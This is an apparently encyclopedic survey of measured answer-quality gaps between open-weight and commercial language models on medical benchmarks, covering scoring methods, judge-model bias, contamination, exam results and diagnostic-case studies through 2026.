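# Gaps in answer quality between open-weight and commercial language models on medical questions

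## Open-weight models, commercial models and the ways to measure a gap

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training on a vast body of writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Patients, students and doctors ask these models medical questions. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have generally scored below the best commercial models, which companies offer only as a service. The gap is the difference in measured answer quality between the best commercial model and the best open-weight model in the same test.

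A language model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights and run it on their own computers, regardless of who made it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the maker must also supply the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into units the model can process), an account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it. A commercial model, also called proprietary or closed, is available only through its maker's service. People send in text and get text back, but they cannot inspect the procedure that processes it. In late 2026 the leading commercial models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Open-weight models include Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Amazon's Ergo and many of Alibaba's Qwen models.

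Open-weight models are rarely open source. Lambert (2026) reserves that term in *Open Language Models* for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore seldom check even an open-weight model for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in its training data.

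The terms "open-weight" and "commercial" describe models rather than companies, since one company can release both kinds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of August 2025 as open-weight, and Google gives away the weights of its medical model MedGemma. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B but sells Qwen3-Max only as a service. A model's category can also change. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a commercial model when it appeared on Moonshot's paid service on 23 October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and it became open-weight when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

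Anyone with a model's weights can alter it. Medical fine-tuning trains a general model further on medical material. Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model needs less memory and fits on cheaper machines, though this may reduce the quality of its answers.

### Why the gap matters

A hospital that wants to keep patients' records in-house can run an open-weight model on its own servers. Google built MedGemma 2, released on 3 December 2026, partly for this purpose. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents the model as a basis for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. If open-weight models answer medical questions much less well than commercial ones, such a hospital gets worse answers in exchange for privacy. People who use tools that outside developers build on open models also get worse answers. *Google deepens clinical AI push with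 new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) describes the market for these tools.

The distinction matters to researchers for a different reason. Companies change their commercial models, sometimes without notice, and withdraw old versions. Michaelov and colleagues cite other researchers' test of how well the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognized prime numbers. Performance shifted by as much as 60% between versions. Nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that test, because OpenAI no longer offers either version. Downloaded weights, by contrast, don't change. A commercial service may also add hidden instructions, web search or filters, so its score measures the whole product, while an open-weight model often runs without these additions.

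In April 2026, the three leading open-weight models cost between one-sixth and half as much as leading commercial models of comparable ability, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), a bulletin from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on the firm's general index, compared with 58 for Opus, according to Willison.

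### How tests score an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In the simplest medical benchmarks, the model picks one of several options, a program compares the chosen letter with the answer key, and the score is the percentage correct. This method is inexpensive and needs no judgement. But a model that guesses among four options still scores about 25%, and the options give it a list of candidate answers that no patient would supply. The score also depends on instruction following, which means doing what the request asks in both form and content. A model that knows the answer but writes a paragraph where the program expects a letter may get no credit. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates them.

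Free-text answers need a rubric, a list of criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. Suppose a parent asks about a feverish baby, and the rubric gives 5 points for urging a prompt visit to a doctor and 3 for asking the baby's age, and subtracts 4 for recommending aspirin. An answer that urges the visit but doesn't ask the age earns 5 of 8 points, or 62.5%. If it also recommends aspirin, its score drops to 1 of 8. HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations.

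Human ratings, in which doctors or patients score answers or choose the better of two, come closest to actual use. They are slow and expensive, so samples stay small, and the raters disagree. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement between physicians on HealthBench ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between physicians and a grading model was almost the same, at 0.57 to 0.71.

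### Model judges

Few research groups could pay doctors to check tens of thousands of criteria for every new model, so most rubric benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies that used model judges. Where researchers had compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied a good deal by task. The review also notes that judges may favour the first answer in a pair, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and answers from models related to the judge.

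A judge model's bias towards answers from its own family is the most troublesome for comparisons of open-weight and commercial models, because the judge is usually commercial. Li, Akhtar and colleagues examined 49 healthcare studies and found that 36 used OpenAI's GPT models as judges, 27 of them exclusively. Across all 49 studies, 36 did not test for bias. A GPT judge that favours GPT answers widens the measured gap when OpenAI has the best commercial model in the test. It may also overrate gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family.

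Self-preference bias can be as large as the gaps being measured. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that it shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges from different model families. On a separate test with checkable criteria, using a panel reduced the bias but did not remove it.

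Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing the models' names. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.73 and 0.32 for the two open-weight Qwen judges. Showing the names barely changed the result, so hiding them does not remove the bias. Answers that were twice as long also ranked 1.31 places better.

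Two checks are evidence that judges can apply a rubric accurately. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, the mean scores from three judges differed by less than 3%. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a GPT judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. Neither check tested self-preference, because both used answers from a model unrelated to any of the judges (Claude Opus 4.7 in one, the open-weight GLM-5 in the other).

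### Four ways to state a gap

The usual way to measure the gap is to subtract one model's score from the other's. If a commercial model scores 95 and an open-weight model scores 90, the gap is 5 points.

The ratio of errors is another way to express the same result. Per hundred questions, the first model makes 5 errors and the second makes 10, twice as many. Scores of 55 and 50 are also 5 points apart, but they correspond to 45 and 50 errors, a ratio of only 1.1. Near the top of the scale, the ratio reveals differences that look trivial in points. It is also unstable there, since scores of 99 and 98 also give a ratio of two, even though on a hundred-question test they differ by a single question.

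Chance affects both figures. If each model's results are treated as an independent sample, the standard error of the difference between scores of 95 and 90 is about 3.7 points on a hundred questions, so the 5-point gap could easily be luck. On a thousand questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points. The ratio suits multiple choice better than rubrics, where a lost point may reflect an omission rather than a mistake.

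A model's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over tests. It depends on which other models are included, and it ignores margins, so a model that is only slightly better in every comparison has a win rate of 100%. The experiment by Ansari and colleagues shows how much these measures can differ when applied to the same answers.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) |
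|---|---|---|
| Mean rubric score, out of 25 | 23.1 | 17.5 |
| Points lost | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Mean place among eight models | 1.89 | 6.52 |
| Win rate, worked out from mean place | 87% | 21% |
| Share of first places | 69.3% | 0.4% |

In the first row, Qwen3.5-122B looks like a decent model behind a better one, while the last row shows that it almost never gives the best answer. Both descriptions fit the rankings, which came entirely from model judges because the physicians' review was still incomplete. The gap is not at its narrowest here, since Qwen3.5-122B has 122 billion weights and the largest open-weight models of 2026 have a trillion or more.

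The remaining measure is lag, the time between a commercial model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Lag is easy to understand, but measuring it requires dated scores for many models on one scale. The estimates for 2026 therefore come from general tests, including coding and physics, and not from medical tests.

### The general lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model about three months behind commercial models on 3 December 2026. Raschka took an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counted back to the day a publicly available commercial model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

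This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights. Measured at release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in mid-2026, so it has not narrowed steadily. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

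The choice of tests affects the measured lag more than the choice of index does. The post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Contamination or training aimed at well-known tests could explain part of the difference. Either would make open-weight models look closer to commercial models on published exam questions than they are in use.

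The three-month figure also may not apply to medicine, because medical questions draw heavily on factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis found in April 2026 that the best open-weight model was 6 points behind on its general index, down from about 13 a year before. On its test of factual knowledge, which penalizes made-up answers, the three leading open-weight models scored between −10 and +6, while the three leading commercial models scored between +20 and +33.

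### Matching generations

With lags this short, a comparison between models of different ages mostly reflects their release dates. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146. That is 17 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o (129) but about 7 points below GPT-5.2 (154), which came out in the same month as DeepSeek-V3.2. A fair comparison therefore uses models of the same generation, meaning models released within about half a year of one another.

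Even a well-matched pair of models may be old by the time the results appear. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 PubMed records on language models in healthcare, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For the 5,775 records that allowed it, they measured the time between the release of the newest model a paper named and the paper's publication. The mean rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) to about eighteen (6.08 quarters). Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the ageing that would have occurred if they had kept using the 2023 mix of models. The median model age was three months for preprints and 21 months for randomised trials.

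The eighteen-month figure is rough and probably too high. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts, counted every mention of "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, and dated models from a hand-made table with no release later than 2025. The table has no DeepSeek model after R1 and only one Kimi release, from 2023, so a spring 2026 paper that named only Kimi K2.5, then a few months old, would count as testing a model two and a half years old. However, they also credited each paper with the newest available version of any model family it named, which tends to lower the estimate.

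Head-to-head comparisons tend to name newer models than randomised trials do, and to identify them more precisely. In the same table, about a quarter of the comparisons named only model families with no release since 2023, compared with 62% of the trials. The comparisons also gave a version, access date or similar detail in 83% of abstracts, compared with half for the trials. Without that detail, a reader of the abstract cannot tell which generation of model was tested.

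## Medical exam questions, 2022 to 2026

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Researchers have tested both kinds of model on it since 2022 and 2023, so it gives the longest view of the gap. The test set has 1,273 questions, which average about 117 words and offer four options each. The pass mark is 60%, and the usual reference score for human experts is 87%. A question of this type might read:

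> A 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure has had a dry cough for three weeks. Two months ago she began taking lisinopril. She does not smoke and has no fever, heartburn or breathlessness. Her blood pressure is 128/78, her lungs are clear and her chest X-ray is normal. A urine test shows raised albumin. What is the most appropriate next step?
>
> A. Replace lisinopril with enalapril
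> B. Replace lisinopril with losartan
> C. Replace lisinopril with amlodipine
> D. Continue lisinopril and add codeine syrup

The answer is B. Lisinopril and enalapril are both ACE inhibitors, a class of drugs that often causes a dry cough. Amlodipine would lower the patient's blood pressure but would not protect her kidneys as losartan does. A model has to know several facts and combine them to answer the question.

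### From Codex to o1-preview

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tested OpenAI's commercial model Codex in late 2022. They gave it five solved examples before each question, had it generate 100 answers with reasoning, and took the most frequent answer. It scored 60.2%, just over the pass mark. In September 2023 they reported 62.5% for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B, which has less than half as many weights as Codex. Vicuna 1.5, an open-weight model with only 13 billion weights, beat both versions of Llama 2 they compared it with (presumably those of its own size). They attributed this to the quality of its training data.

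Liévin and colleagues concluded that open models were narrowing the gap. By then, however, two commercial models from 2023 had outscored Codex. Their results table lists GPT-4 at 86.1% and Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 at 86.5%. Llama 2 scored 24 points lower than Med-PaLM 2 and made 2.8 times as many errors. The two commercial scores came from other teams using other prompts, so the 24-point gap is approximate. But prompting is unlikely to explain most of it, because the best combination of prompts that Liévin and colleagues found for InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, raised its score by only 7 points.

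In *Benchmarking proprietary and open-source language and vision-language models for gastroenterology clinical reasoning*, Al Shabeeb, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested models from late 2024 on multiple-choice questions in the style of the gastroenterology board exam. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 82.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74.0%. The best open-weight models were Llama 3.3 70B at 65.7% and Qwen 2.5 72B at 61.0%. Llama 3.3 70B therefore scored 16.3 points lower than o1-preview and made 1.9 times as many errors.

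About half of that gap is due to o1-preview alone, an early example of a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not work that way, led Llama 3.3 by only 8.3 points. Model size also affected scores. The best of the small quantized models, an 11-billion-weight Llama 3.2, scored 51.7%, 14 points below the larger Llama 3.3. Quantization had little effect, since the small models scored about the same at full precision. The fall in the gap from 24 points to 16 is not clear evidence of a trend, because the two comparisons used different exams.

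### When the model is given the facts

MedQA gives the model only the question, so the model has to supply the medical knowledge. BioASQ, a yearly contest in biomedical question answering, has a task that provides much of that knowledge by pairing each question with relevant passages from PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. Stachura, Konieczna and Nowak (2025), in *Are Smaller Open-Weight LLMs Closing the Gap to Proprietary Models*, entered the 2025 contest with open-weight models, mostly of 14 billion weights or fewer, and compared them with commercial models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

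Their retrieval step converted the question and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and kept the ten passages closest to the question. The team instructed the model to answer strictly from those passages. For questions that called for a name or a list of names, they added three similar questions from earlier contests as examples. Software also forced each answer into the required format. Retrieval thus supplied the facts, and the examples and software reduced how much the model had to rely on its own ability to follow instructions, but it still had to find the answer in the passages and leave out everything else.

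The team also combined models into ensembles. The models voted on yes/no questions, and for other questions the team kept the most common answers. In the third of four rounds, an ensemble of five quantized open-weight models scored 0.633 on list questions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong and missing entries. GPT-4.1 scored 0.615, an ensemble of three commercial models scored 0.608, and Phi-4, a single open-weight model with 14 billion weights, scored 0.596. On questions that asked for one name, GPT-4.1 scored 0.510 and the open-weight ensemble scored 0.463.

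In the fourth round, four open-weight models at full precision again beat the team's all-commercial entries on list questions. One of the commercial entries, which combined four models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered every yes/no question correctly.

These differences are too small to rank the models. On the third round's yes/no questions, the open-weight ensemble beat the commercial one by 95.5% to 90.9%, a gap equal to one question in 22. Stachura and colleagues do show that small open-weight models can come close to much stronger commercial ones at extracting an answer from good passages. That is useful to a hospital with a well-indexed library, but it is little evidence of the models' own medical knowledge.

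### MedQA in 2026

By 2026 the gap on MedQA had almost closed. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models on the full test set in September. Two commercial models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, tied for first at 94.66%. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, released two to three months earlier, scored 94.42%, or three fewer correct answers. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on an ordinary workstation, reached 91.9%, well above GPT-4's 2023 score.

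Nananukul and Kejriwal included no Claude or Gemini models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by the KMed Team at the South Korean internet company NAVER, covers both families. It reports scores of 96.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 95.2% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in its test. The gap is 1.3 points, or about 17 questions on a test of MedQA's size, and GLM-5.2 made 1.4 times as many errors as Gemini.

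In *MedPRMBench* (April 2026), the gap is much larger, with the best open-weight model trailing the best commercial one by 6.7 points on MedQA. The researchers limited the open-weight models' output to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. This limit may account for part of the gap, because a model that reasons at length can run out of room before it gives its answer.

### Saturation

In September 2026, the US company OpenEvidence announced that its commercial model Darwin had answered every MedQA question correctly. Bruce (2026) reported this as the first perfect score in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. The test had 660 questions, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. On the same questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. Darwin and GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore six questions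 apart.

Scores this high also depend on which questions a tester picks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.1% on OpenEvidence's 660 questions but 96.4% in the KMed team's test, so OpenEvidence's questions are probably easier or cleaner than the full set. OpenEvidence had already announced a perfect score on the licensing exam for an earlier model (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*). Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) then tested the company's tool on 500 randomly drawn MedQA questions in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It answered 89.6% correctly, and GPT-5 answered 96.2% correctly.

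Some of the remaining errors are in the answer keys. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions from MedQA and three other benchmarks. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed all 107 and judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous in 65 cases. No clinician checked these verdicts, and models that learned from the same web pages can share a mistake. Only 12 of the 107 questions come from MedQA, about 1% of its test set, so bad keys alone don't explain why scores cluster at 95%.

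Easy questions explain more of the similarity in scores. All twelve models, including the weak Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, correctly answered the same 52% of MedQA questions. Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry for a 1,000-question version, *MedHELM MedQA*, marks the test as saturated. A November 2026 audit of clinicians' questions dropped saturated tests.

Contamination has the same effect. When Vishwanath and colleagues repeated their comparison with newer models, peer reviewers objected that general models train on the answers to such questions, JMIR reported. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing models only the four options and asking them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four. On average, the models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest, so familiarity seems to help, but most of the score doesn't depend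 on it. Some of the difference may also arise because easy questions are easier to reconstruct.

Multiple-choice options make the gap look smaller. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the questions from MedQA and two similar benchmarks without the options, and a judge model compared each free-text answer with the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro grew from about 1 point with the options to about 6 points without them, at roughly 66% against 60% (figures worked out from the published cost per correct answer). Some questions make little sense without their options, which exaggerates the overall fall but is less likely to explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro fell further, since both models faced the same questions.

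On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best commercial models scored 83.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 1.4 points behind. These scores are low enough that a larger gap could have shown, so some of the narrowing looks real, at least against the two commercial models in that study.

### A harder exam

MedXpertQA is a better check than MedQA because it contains difficult questions from licensing and specialty exams. Darwin, which answered every MedQA question correctly, scored 72.8% on it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. If the gap between open-weight and commercial models is small on MedQA only because the test is too easy, it should be larger on MedXpertQA.

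The KMed team tested the same models on both exams under the same conditions. It used the text-only part of MedXpertQA, ran each exam ten times and averaged the results. The scores below are percentages, with the models allowed to reason before answering. They exclude NAVER's own medical model because the company had not yet released it.

| Model | Type | MedQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | commercial | 96.5 | 71.3 |
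| Claude Opus 5 | commercial | 96.3 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | commercial | 96.4 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 94.4 | 58.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 95.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | open-weight | 95.1 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | open-weight | 94.8 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open-weight | 94.3 | 44.0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | open-weight | 92.3 | 38.6 |

The gap between open-weight and commercial models widens from 1.3 points on MedQA to 12.7 on MedXpertQA. It was 3.5 points on an exam of middling difficulty, English translations of Israel's specialist board questions from 2022. The ratio of errors hardly changes, with the best open-weight model making about 1.4 times as many errors as the best commercial one on both MedQA and MedXpertQA. The MedQA ratio is uncertain because it is based on only a few dozen errors per model. Still, a ceiling effect on MedQA would produce this pattern. The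 open-weight models have a similar relative disadvantage on both exams, but the models make too few errors on MedQA for it to amount to many points.

The size of the gap on MedXpertQA depends heavily on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Without it, the gap would be 3.7 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads Gemma 4 31B by less than one point. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma. The comparison omits the newest models of both kinds, such as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it describes the field some months before the report appeared in November. It also covers only questions in English, so exams in other languages need separate tests.

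Several open-weight models also lose more accuracy when they answer without reasoning first. On MedXpertQA, GLM-5.2 dropped from 51.4% to 30.0% and Qwen3.5-397B from 51.1% to 35.9%, while Gemma 4 31B lost about 5 points and Claude Opus 5 less than 2. A hospital that turns reasoning off to get faster answers could therefore face a much wider gap than the table shows, depending on which model it uses.

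That choice matters a lot even with reasoning on. Gemma 4 31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B are almost the same size and score within about 2 points of each other on MedQA, but they are 20 points apart on MedXpertQA.

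## Difficult diagnostic cases, published and new

A doctor with a puzzling patient has to think of the diagnosis unaided, without the list of options that exam questions provide. The usual test of that ability uses the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each describes a real patient and ends with the established diagnosis. The 300 cases in *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark built on these records, have a median length of 1,036 words. A model reads the case without the discussion and writes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. The journal favours unusual and difficult cases, so the results are a poor guide to how models perform in routine practice.

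### Llama 3.1 405B against GPT-4

Buckley, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses*, gave 70 of these cases to Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in August 2024. Llama had no internet access. For GPT-4, they reused the graded answers from a 2023 study of the same 70 cases.

Two physicians independently scored each of Llama's lists and settled disagreements by discussion. A list scored 5 if it included the actual diagnosis, 4 if it included something very close, 3 if it included a closely related condition that might have helped, 2 if it included a related condition that was unlikely to help, and 0 if it included nothing close. The diagnosis's position on the list did not affect the score. In a case of neurosyphilis, GPT-4 listed syphilis tenth out of twelve conditions and scored 5, while Llama left it out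 and scored 2. In a case of Langerhans cell histiocytosis, a rare disease of immune cells, Llama listed the diagnosis first and GPT-4 scored 0.

Llama listed the correct diagnosis in 49 of the 70 cases (70%) and GPT-4 in 45 (64%). Llama ranked it first in 29 cases (41%) and GPT-4 in 26 (37%). Neither difference is statistically significant. The P value for the first is 0.35, and a difference of three cases out of 70 cannot reach significance in the test that Buckley and colleagues used. The GPT-4 scores are also less certain than Llama's, because the graders in the 2023 study agreed on 66% of scores before discussion, compared with 78% for Llama's answers.

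How large a difference could 70 cases detect? Both models answered the same cases, so only the cases that one model got right and the other missed can separate them. The P value of 0.35 fits 18 such cases, 11 in Llama's favour and 7 in GPT-4's. The smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(σ² / n)

where n is the number of cases and σ² is the variance of the difference between the models on a single case. Here σ² is about 0.25 and n is 70, so Δ is about 0.17, or 17 points. Detecting the observed difference of 6 points would take about 600 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from Llama 6 points behind to Llama 17 points ahead. The study therefore can't establish that the models are equal, but it does make a large GPT-4 lead unlikely.

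OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it was 17 months old when Llama was tested and two years old when the results appeared. By then OpenAI had a stronger model, o1-preview, which had scored 16 points higher than the best open-weight model on the gastroenterology questions. Arjun Manrai, the senior author, told Harvard Medical School's news service that it was "stunning that the Llama models caught up so quickly" (Gaige, in *Open-Source AI Matches Top Proprietary LLM in Solving Tough Medical Cases*). The result suggests that Llama was at most 17 months behind commercial models, rather than level with them.

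### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, ran it on 100 NEJM cases and compared it with the same 2023 results for GPT-4. R1's main diagnosis was correct in 35% of cases, against 39% for GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although R1 listed more possible diagnoses per case (about 12 against 9), its lists included the correct one in only 48% of cases, against 64% for GPT-4, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.036).

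R1 scored 48% in Chan and colleagues' study, against 70% for Llama 3.1 405B in Buckley and colleagues' study, which would make R1 a much weaker diagnostician. That is hard to believe, since R1 beat the same Llama model by 92% to 83% on US licensing exam questions in another study. Chan and colleagues used different cases and graders, and stricter grading alone could explain the gap. A comparison that reuses old results can't separate differences between the models from differences in grading.

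*Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks* (Tordjman, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the study with the licensing questions, avoided this problem by testing all its models itself. It compared R1 with Llama 3.1 405B and with OpenAI's o1, a commercial reasoning model of R1's generation. On NEJM cases, R1 scored 57% and o1 55% (P = 0.76). On cases from a second database, Médicilline, R1 scored 74% and o1 76% (P = 0.06). On the licensing questions, R1 scored 92% and o1 95% (P = 0.04).

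Graders also rated the models' diagnostic reasoning, giving R1 an average of 3.61, o1 3.22 and Llama 3.13. On summaries of imaging reports, o1 scored higher than R1, with 4.8 out of 5 compared with 4.5. So in early 2025 the best open-weight model roughly matched a leading commercial one on written cases, and this time the two models were equally recent.

Sandmann and colleagues also compared DeepSeek with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 125 clinical cases. *Battle of the artificial intelligence*, a study of questions about urinary incontinence, reports that Sandmann's team found fabricated statements in the models' answers.

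### GPT-5 and cases with images

The near-tie did not persist in the next generation, at least among the models tested. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran eight models on 61 NEJM cases, 20 times each, at several reasoning settings. GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis first 43.9% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting and 58.0% at the low setting. An open-weight Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters did so 21.3% of the time without reasoning and 35.2% with it.

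GPT-5's lead is about 23 points either way. If the two models disagreed as often as Llama and GPT-4 did, 61 cases would be enough to detect a difference of about 18 points, so the lead is probably real. But it may overstate the general gap between open-weight and commercial models, because much larger open-weight models than this Qwen3 existed by then.

Lopez and colleagues also showed the models a doctor's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis. The share of lists that included the correct diagnosis then fell by 17.2 points for the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and by 11.7 points for Qwen3 without reasoning, but by only 3.9 points for Qwen3 with reasoning. The commercial GPT-4o had the largest fall, 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Resistance to a doctor's misleading input seems to depend more on a model's age and use of reasoning than on whether its weights are open.

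Open-weight models do much worse when a case includes images. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared 15 models. GPT-5 gave a completely correct diagnosis in 33.9% of cases, while the best open-weight model on that measure, Qwen3-VL-32B, did so in 11.2%. The gap is smaller with partial credit (1.14 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 2) because the open-weight models more often came close without getting the diagnosis right.

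*CaseScope* (2026) covers pathology, where the diagnosis depends on tissue images. The four commercial models tested named the exact disease in 30.3% to 60.6% of cases, and the 28 open-weight models did so in 2.1% to 30.0%. The researchers also asked each question as multiple choice, with ten possible diagnoses listed in ten different orders. The best open-weight model got 50.6% right in a single order, but no open-weight model got more than 17.9% right in all ten, compared with 31.9% to 61.7% for the commercial models. Much of the open-weight models' multiple-choice score therefore depended on the order of the options. Two of the three open-weight models that were best at naming the disease had only 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the benchmark may understate what the largest open-weight models can do.

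### Contamination and how to test for it

Contamination could affect results on all these NEJM cases, because the journal prints the diagnosis and a model may recall it instead of working it out. Chan and colleagues dismissed this possibility for R1 based on the model's description of its own training data, as ending in July 2024 and excluding subscription journals. Such descriptions are weak evidence. Most of the 100 cases appeared before July 2024, and diagnoses also circulate outside the paywall, in abstracts and online discussions.

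The standard check for memorization compares a model's scores on cases published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. The model cannot have memorized the newer cases, so a lower score on them suggests that memory helped with the older ones.

A model can score lower on new cases than on published ones even if it never saw the published ones in training. The new cases may be harder, or they may depend on drugs and guidelines that postdate the training data. Comparing models helps separate these causes from contamination. Suppose a commercial model falls from 60% on published cases to 55% on new ones, while an open-weight model falls from 55% to 45%. Harder cases could explain a 5-point fall in both, but the gap has also grown from 5 points to 10. The extra 5 points suggest that contamination had raised the open-weight model's score on published cases more, unless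 the new cases are especially hard for weaker models.

Buckley and colleagues ran a simple version of the check. Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, so they tested it on 22 more cases published between January and July 2024. It listed the correct diagnosis in 16 (73%) and ranked it first in 10 (45%), slightly better than on the older cases. That is reassuring, but with 22 cases the 95% confidence interval for the 73% figure is about 52% to 87%, so a moderate drop in accuracy could go unnoticed. They reported no GPT-4 scores for the newer cases, so the gap between the two models on those cases is unknown.

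One remedy is to keep the cases private, as with the diagnostic set InclusionMed-DxFiles. Another is to keep collecting new ones.

### LiveMedBench

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *LiveMedBench*. Every week their software gathers new cases from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, where verified physicians answer questions. By February 2026 they had 2,756 cases, none posted before 2023. Language models turn each discussion into a patient history, a question and the physician's advice, and discard cases where the advice contradicts published medical evidence. A small Qwen3 model then turns the advice into a rubric of about six criteria, each worth −10 to 10 points, and GPT-4.1 uses it to grade the tested models' answers.

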